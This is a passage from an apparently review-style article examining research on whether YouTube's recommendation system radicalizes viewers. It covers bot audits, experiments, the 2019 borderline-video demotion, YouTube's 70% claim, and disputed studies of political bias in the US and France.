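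In another test, bots copied the watch histories of far-right viewers and then switched to a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos largely disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the home page after 90.

Reason's *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (2024) reported the result under a headline that is accurate for someone who clicks without choosing, but real viewers choose. The people whose histories the bots copied were also using YouTube with its recommendations. If a sidebar of 30 videos contains one extreme video, a bot clicking at random will pick it once in 30 tries on average, while someone drawn to such videos may click it every time. The formula attributes the difference to the viewer's preference, even though the recommender supplied the video. The experiment therefore shows that people's choices made their viewing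 more partisan than random clicking would have, but it does not show what they would have watched if YouTube had no recommendations.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also had to compress several months of viewing into two or three days. They ran the bots in early 2023, so their results can't show how the recommender behaved when Tufekci was using it.

### Whether views change

Watching an extremist video doesn't necessarily change the viewer's mind. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. They built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos. Some participants received politically balanced recommendations, and others received slanted ones that imitated filter bubbles or rabbit holes. Participants chose what to watch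 and then answered questions about policy.

The slanted recommendations had little effect on participants' opinions. Because the researchers controlled what was recommended, they could separate the effect of recommendations from that of people's existing tastes, which isn't possible with viewing records. But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, while Tufekci's restaurant analogy describes tastes that change over many meals. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people.

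Chandio and Nithyanand (2025) surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later for *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*. They asked whether respondents would support illegal or violent action on issues such as abortion and immigration. They compared the viewing records of 52 people who had become substantially more extreme with those of 286 whose views had barely changed.

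The videos watched by the more extreme group had 6.8% more angry language and 13% more grievance language. The channels this group favoured also produced videos that were 39.8% angrier, though many were news channels, including CNN and Fox. The group's exposure to angry language fell by about 31% between the first and last quarters of the year, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that increasing exposure to anger makes people extreme.

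The researchers also used a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series, such as anger in newly produced videos, improve predictions of another, such as anger in the videos people watch. For the more extreme group, each of these helped predict the other with a lag of three days. This could mean that video makers and their audiences feed each other's anger, but news events could also drive both. Chandio and Nithyanand reported the time lags that gave the strongest results, which makes chance findings more likely. They also had no data on recommendations, so their study can't separate the recommender's role from the video makers'.

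### Why the results differ

The studies differ in who chose the videos, when the researchers collected the data, and what they counted as extreme.

| Study | Period | Who chose the videos | What counted as extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Comments to 2019; recommendations from mid-2019 | Commenters; simulated random clicks | 84 alt-right channels |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, panel | 2016–2019 | Real viewers | Far-right channels, using earlier researchers' labels |
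| Chen, Nyhan and colleagues | July–December 2020 | Real viewers | 290 channels from researchers' and watchdogs' lists |
| Brown and colleagues | Fall 2020 | Real users, freely or by a rule | Position on a left–right scale |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, bots | Histories from 2021–2022, bots from 2023 | Real viewers, then a rule | Channels over two standard deviations from the average |

The same viewing can produce different findings because researchers classify channels differently. In the 2019 study, Horta Ribeiro's team put Joe Rogan in the Intellectual Dark Web and the commentator Stefan Molyneux in the alt-lite. In the 2020 study, Chen and Nyhan's team classified Rogan's channel as "alternative" and Molyneux's as extremist. A viewer who followed a recommendation from Rogan to Molyneux could count as having fallen down a rabbit hole in the 2020 study but would not have reached the alt-right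 in the 2019 one.

Most of the reassuring results are also averages, which can hide harm to a few people. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes an earlier analysis of 527 participants from Brown's project, 14 of whom ended up with recommendations that were both unusually extreme and unusually narrow. This share, about 3%, is the same as in Chen and Nyhan's count, though the definitions differ. On a service with over 250 million American users, even 1% would be more than 2.5 million people. One extreme recommendation is far from radicalization, but these studies are too small to show much about the people for whom such recommendations might matter most. Haroon and colleagues did find drift among sock puppets (automated accounts with chosen viewing histories) trained on far-right videos.

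YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, so the dates of the evidence matter. The commenters' migration between 2017 and 2018 came before that change, while the recommendations that Horta Ribeiro, Chen, Brown and the bots recorded all came after YouTube announced it. The Nielsen panel is the best evidence here on the earlier period. It counts against a strong pull within sessions even then, but it doesn't record what YouTube recommended. Tufekci could have been right about the recommender in 2016 even if the later findings are correct.

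### What outside researchers can see

YouTube's application programming interface (API), through which software can request information about videos and channels, has been a poor tool for this research. It limited how much data Ledwich and Zaitsev could retrieve and how long they could keep it, so they wrote their own software to collect recommendations from the website. When the Nielsen researchers requested details of missing videos, the API didn't return a reason for their absence, so the researchers couldn't use it to tell whether YouTube had removed a video for extremism or its owner had made it private.

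Outside researchers who study real accounts depend on volunteers, and heavy viewers of extremist videos are rare and may be unlikely to volunteer. Bots can imitate these viewers, but Hosseinmardi's team needed more than 150 Google accounts to do it. To compare similar viewers with and without a given kind of recommendation, Liu's team had to build an imitation of YouTube, and the experiment lasted 23 minutes. YouTube's engineers could run such a comparison over many months, since they already test changes to the recommender on live audiences.

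## Conspiracy videos, the 2019 changes and claims of political bias

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer conspiracy videos. Outside researchers had started recording its recommendations three months earlier, which let them compare recommendations from before and after the change.

Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, had argued since 2017 that the recommender promoted falsehoods. Critics reasoned that conspiracy theories hold people's attention because they are novel and provocative, so a system that learns from attention will recommend more of them. YouTube replied that it had seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, and that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than videos saying the Earth is round. But YouTube wrote this in 2021, after two years of demoting flat-earth videos, which would have reduced their views.

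### Counting conspiracy videos

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, monitored about 1,100 popular news and information channels from October 2018 to February 2020. Every day, their software recorded the first 20 videos that YouTube suggested watching after each channel's newest video. They kept the 1,000 most frequently recommended videos each day and analyzed more than 8 million recommendations. The software had no account or viewing history.

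The team trained a classifier on about 1,100 videos, roughly half of them conspiratorial. A conspiratorial video's main argument generally had to explain events as secret plots, contradict scientific consensus, rely on supposedly privileged information instead of evidence, and be impossible to disprove. The classifier then gave every recommended video a score between 0 and 1. A video with a score of 0.7 that YouTube recommended 100 times counted as 70 conspiratorial recommendations, and videos scoring below 0.5 counted as zero.

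The researchers checked a sample of 340 videos by hand. Of those the classifier scored above 0.5, 78% were conspiratorial, and it caught 86% of the conspiratorial videos in the sample. Viewers' comments accounted for 64% of the weight in the final score, and the video's transcript for 14%. The word "they" in a comment was a strong sign of a conspiracy video. This method works well when a video attracts believers, but it can also flag a video that debunks a conspiracy theory if believers argue in the comments.

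At the peak in late 2018, almost 10% of the recommendations were for conspiracy videos. When the researchers gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, because more people see them, the peak was about 6%. The largest topics were alternative science and history (such as claims that aliens built the pyramids), religious prophecies, and political conspiracies such as QAnon, which grew out of coded messages from an anonymous user claiming access to government secrets.

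### How the demotion works

In its January announcement, YouTube gave three examples of what it would recommend less: fake miracle cures, claims that the Earth is flat, and blatantly false claims about events like the September 11 attacks. It said the change would affect less than 1% of the videos on the service.

The process starts with people YouTube calls external evaluators, who judge whether a video is inaccurate, deceptive, insensitive or intolerant, and whether it could cause harm. According to YouTube's December 2019 post *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, each video gets up to nine opinions, and doctors advise on videos about medical treatments. The evaluators follow public guidelines, which Gizmodo identified as Google's manual of more than 160 pages for people who rate its search results.

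YouTube combines the opinions into a score for how likely the video is to be borderline or to contain harmful misinformation. It then trains a classifier to predict these judgments, because people could never watch every video. The classifier scores all the other videos, and YouTube demotes any classed as borderline. In its posts, YouTube doesn't say how far it demotes them.

A demoted video stays online, and people can still find it through search or in recommendations for channels they subscribe to. YouTube says it doesn't remove such videos because misinformation changes quickly and there is often no clear consensus on what counts. The evaluators have no part in removals. According to YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations*, a separate group of reviewers enforces the rules on what people may post.

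A spokesperson told Gizmodo that "we don't determine what is borderline under our policies" and that YouTube relies on the evaluators. The evaluators do make the individual ratings, but YouTube chose the guidelines, built the classifier and decided what happens to the videos it flags.

The demotion overrides the proxy that the recommender optimizes, whereas satisfaction surveys are meant to improve it. YouTube will therefore limit recommendations of a borderline video even to viewers who would rate it highly.

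### What the 70% figure measures

In June 2019, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that the change had cut watch time from recommendations of these videos by more than 50% in the United States. By December the reduction had reached 70%, after more than 30 changes to the system.

The 70% is the average drop in the time Americans spent watching borderline videos reached through recommendations of channels they didn't subscribe to. YouTube compared four weeks in September and October 2019 with the time in January when it first took action. The figure excludes viewing by subscribers and viewing that began with a search or a link from another website.

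Because of these exclusions, total viewing of borderline videos could have fallen by much less than 70%. Suppose people spent 100 hours on such videos, including 30 hours on recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. A 70% fall in those 30 hours would cut total viewing by only 21% if nothing else changed. The 30 hours are hypothetical, but YouTube said in 2021 that most views of borderline videos came from other sources. Subscribers also accounted for 85% of views of extremist channels in the 2020 browser-extension study by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues. The demotion was aimed at people who might stumble on these videos, and it could work well for them while barely affecting committed viewers.

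YouTube also decided which videos counted as borderline, and it wouldn't release the data behind the figure. The Wired article *YouTube's Plot to Silence Conspiracy Theories* concluded that nobody outside the company could confirm its claims, though it noted that fans of conspiracy videos complained that the videos had become hard to find.

### The outside measurement

Faddoul and colleagues also found a large fall in the conspiratorial share of recommendations. It dropped steadily from April 2019 and briefly reached 3% in early June, down from a peak of almost 10%. They called YouTube's figures mostly consistent with their own.

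But the share of recommendations that led to conspiracy videos, weighted by popularity, was lowest in May 2019 and then rose. By February 2020 it was only 40% below its level at the January 2019 announcement. A plain count gives recommendations beside obscure and popular videos equal weight, so YouTube could lower it by cutting conspiracy recommendations on many small channels without changing much of what large audiences saw.

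YouTube's 70% and the 40% from Faddoul and colleagues could both be correct. YouTube measured how long people watched, while Faddoul and colleagues measured what the site recommended to an anonymous visitor. They may also have counted different videos. The team found few recommendations of videos about flat earth, miracle cures or September 11, the examples YouTube had named. It found none promoting coronavirus conspiracies, although many such videos were on the site. YouTube continued to recommend videos about prophecies and aliens. It may not have regarded all of those as harmful, in which case its measure would have fallen further than theirs.

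Much of the change happened at the level of whole channels. Before April 2019, the ten channels with the most conspiratorial recommendations supplied more than 20% of all such recommendations, and afterwards they supplied less than 0.5%. Five other channels, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. Faddoul and colleagues suspected that YouTube had put these channels on an approved list and was letting their more dubious videos through. That is possible, but the classifier could also have mislabelled an ordinary UFO documentary as a conspiracy video because of its comments.

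The team offered three explanations for the rebound: video makers had learned to get around the system, YouTube had replaced manual decisions with less accurate automated ones, or it had relaxed its standards. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

An anonymous visitor also doesn't see what YouTube recommends to a believer. Even for anonymous visitors, YouTube was more likely to recommend a conspiracy video after another conspiracy video than after other videos, though this effect weakened during 2019. In 2022 James Bisbee, Megan Brown and colleagues reported that YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result of the 2020 US election. YouTube had been demoting borderline videos for well over a year by the time of that election. The finding suggests that the people most receptive to these claims were also the most likely to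 see them. It doesn't show that the recommendations caused the doubts, since personalization would produce the same pattern if doubters had already been watching such videos.

### Whether the policy still stands

YouTube probably still demotes borderline videos in 2026, but it now describes the policy less clearly. In June 2025 YouTube said on its website that the policy had applied in every market since March 2021 and that the company was "committed to continuing" it. The stated goal was to keep recommendations of borderline videos from channels the viewer did not subscribe to below 0.5% of views.

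Two European filings from later that year are less specific. YouTube's *Report September 2025* (2025), submitted under the EU's code on disinformation, repeated word for word the previous report's commitment to "curb the spread of harmful misinformation". In its August risk assessment for the European Commission, Google (2025) wrote that content close to breaking YouTube's policies should be handled by promoting high-quality sources and holding creators who earn money from the platform to a higher standard.

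As of June 2026, YouTube's public explanation of the system, *Recommendations*, did not use the word "borderline". YouTube says there that a channel's reputation and quality help determine "how, when, and to whom" it shows the channel's videos, and that external evaluators still contribute. This description is broad enough to fit either the 2019 policy or a much weaker one.

### Claims of suppression

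Some conservatives saw the 2019 change as a way to silence dissent. In *YouTube attempts to improve recommendations by burying controversial, borderline content*, an article for the Canadian outlet The Post Millennial, Holtvluwer warned that voices outside the mainstream would be "slowly edged out" unless YouTube set clear standards.

YouTube answered that the change affected only recommendations and that people could still watch any video that followed its rules. It described this as a balance between free speech and its responsibility to users, and said it wanted diverse voices to flourish, including ones others disagree with.

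That answer deals with removal, but demotion can also deprive a channel that depends on recommendations of much of its audience. When YouTube penalizes a channel for breaking its rules, it emails the owner, naming the rule and the video, and the owner can appeal. The 2019 posts mention no notice or appeal for demotion. An owner whose views suddenly fall can't easily tell whether YouTube has classed the videos as borderline or people have lost interest.

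The complaint about unclear standards is partly justified, but it doesn't settle whether YouTube demotes conservatives because of their politics. Evaluators have to judge whether a video is "insensitive or intolerant", and people on the left and right often disagree about that. But if one side posted more false medical claims, a fair system would also demote more of its videos. To distinguish political bias from fair enforcement, researchers would need a list of the demoted videos and their ratings. Without one, they have studied what YouTube recommends and reached opposite conclusions.

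### Two studies, two directions

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in "Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations", reported signs of a right-wing bias. The same year, Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues published "YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States".

Haroon's team created 100,000 sock puppets in five groups, from very left to very right. Each puppet watched 30 seconds each of 100 videos from its assigned group. The team then recorded each puppet's home page and let it follow "Up next" recommendations for 20 videos.

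To place a video politically, they found people who had tweeted about it and counted how many well-known left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) those people followed:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

With 80 right-wing follows and 20 left-wing ones, the slant is 0.6, which is the threshold for "very right". This method scores each video instead of a whole channel, but the score describes the audience, not the content. If conservatives shared a neutral news clip to mock it, the clip would score as right-wing.

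Most recommendations matched the account's politics. The first video on the home page was left or very left for 77% of the very-left accounts, and right or very right for 82% of the very-right ones. The first eight videos were more mixed, with 57% and 69% on the account's own side. Accounts trained on centrist videos got a right-leaning first video 44% of the time and a centrist one 30%.

Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations of "problematic" channels, using lists from Horta Ribeiro's team and from Ledwich and Zaitsev. Their share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. About 40% of very-right accounts encountered at least one such recommendation, compared with 32% of left and centrist accounts. Over the whole path, these channels made up about 1.4% of recommendations for very-right accounts and 1.1% for very-left ones. That gap is small, and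 because most of the listed channels lean right, matching people with their own side would produce some gap. The lists are also broad, including socialists and religious conservatives as well as QAnon and white nationalist channels.

The videos themselves became only slightly more extreme. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average slant of very-right videos moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right accounts, and that of very-left videos moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts.

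The main evidence for a right-wing bias is that very-right accounts saw more of their own side than very-left accounts did, and that centrist accounts saw more from the right than from the left. A few dozen accounts with an even mix of very-left and very-right videos also got mostly right-leaning home pages.

*Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) summarizes Ibrahim's team as finding that YouTube pulls users away from extreme content and that its recommendations skew left even for accounts with no history. An account with no history differs from one that has watched 100 centrist political videos, so both studies could be right about the accounts they tested.

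### How one set of recommendations supports several headlines

Take three invented accounts, each with ten recommendations:

| Viewing history | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only left-wing videos | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Only right-wing videos | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Both trained accounts get more videos from their own side than from any other group, so one researcher could report that YouTube keeps people in political bubbles. Another could compare the recommendations with what the accounts had watched. The left-wing account had watched only left-wing videos, but 60% of its recommendations were left-wing. The right-wing account had watched only right-wing videos, but 50% of its recommendations were right-wing. By this comparison, YouTube seems to shift people toward the centre, and to shift right-wing users more.

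A third researcher might look only at the account with no history, which gets four left-wing videos and two right-wing ones. This researcher could conclude that YouTube leans left, but only by treating an even split as neutral. Another standard is a random selection from the partisan videos available on YouTube. If 75% of those were left-wing, a selection of six would contain 4.5 left-wing videos on average. By that standard, the account's four would mean that YouTube leans slightly right.

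The result also depends on how researchers label the videos. If two of the four left-wing videos came from a television network that another team considers centrist, that team would count two left-wing videos, six centrist ones and two right-wing ones for the account with no history, and would find no lean.

No neutral baseline is obviously correct. The counterfactual-bot study compared recommendations with what real partisans chose to watch and found the recommendations more moderate. Haroon's team used accounts trained on centrist videos as its baseline. Neither baseline shows how the recommendations compare with everything YouTube could have recommended, which is the comparison an accusation of bias usually implies.

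### France: the far left and the far right

The same problem affects *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026), a study of the 2022 French presidential campaign. The researchers ran more than 12,000 sessions between January and the first round of voting in April. Each session started in a new browser with a random video from YouTube's French news section, and autoplay chose the next four. The researchers labelled the 1,000 most frequently recommended sources, but gave a political label only to politicians and others with clear party ties.

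Far-left politicians received the most recommendations, followed by far-right politicians. The centre, moderate left and moderate right got only a few hundred each. The paper's text gives 444,116 recommendations for the far left and 150,927 for the far right, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with its count of about 303,000 for all YouTube-native creators, the category that includes these politicians. Its statistical models use about 88,000 for the far left and 15,000 for the far right, which gives the same ranking.

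This pattern doesn't fit a simple left-wing or right-wing bias. It was already present at the first step, before the recommender had a viewing history, and autoplay barely strengthened it. Figeac and colleagues call it a structural bias, but they acknowledge they can't tell whether YouTube amplified the extremes or just reflected what was available. The labelled sources included only two centrist channels and five moderate-left ones. Moderate politicians may have relied more on television interviews, which the study would have counted as television.

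The change in news sources is better evidence about the recommender, because it developed during the sessions. Between the first and fifth steps, recommendations of television channels fell from about 96,000 to 74,000, and of newspapers from 24,000 to 8,000, while recommendations of YouTube-native creators rose from 51,000 to 65,000. YouTube had said in 2019 that it was prioritizing authoritative news sources in its "watch next" panels, but autoplay in these sessions led away from established outlets.

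### Browsing elsewhere, and viewers without politics

Google collects data from other websites that use its services, but most audits assume that YouTube draws only on an account's viewing history. Chouaki's team used 100 sock puppets to test whether the outside data affects recommendations, and reported preliminary results in March 2026. The sock puppets in the exposure groups visited 20 news articles a day for five days, some of them partisan and some containing misinformation. Half the test used Chrome, which allowed tracking, and half used Brave, which blocked it.

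In Chrome, but not in Brave, the recommended videos became more similar to claims that fact-checkers had rated false, by 0.0134 on a scale from −1 to 1. The effect is tiny, and a video debunking a false claim would also be similar to it. Chouaki and colleagues haven't yet measured political lean. If the result holds up, an audit with a new browser will miss an effect on real people, even those who have never watched a political video.

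For *Men, algorithms and how YouTube shapes media consumption* (2026), ISD, a research group that studies extremism, tested three accounts with non-political viewing histories. Researchers set up the accounts as American men of about 30 who were interested in cryptocurrency, Minecraft or male stand-up comedians. They used each account to watch and like at least 150 videos on its subject, then recorded its home page every 15 minutes for two weeks.

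Between 3% and 8% of the recommendations were about news and politics, and they came from both left-wing and right-wing sources. ISD found no rabbit holes and no significant amount of extremist material. Its 2022 study used accounts posing as Australian boys and young men, some of which had watched right-wing videos. All the accounts received recommendations leading to creators in the "manosphere", an online network known for hostility to women. In the newer study, the accounts never clicked on a recommendation during the two weeks, so the study can't show where a man would end up if he followed them.
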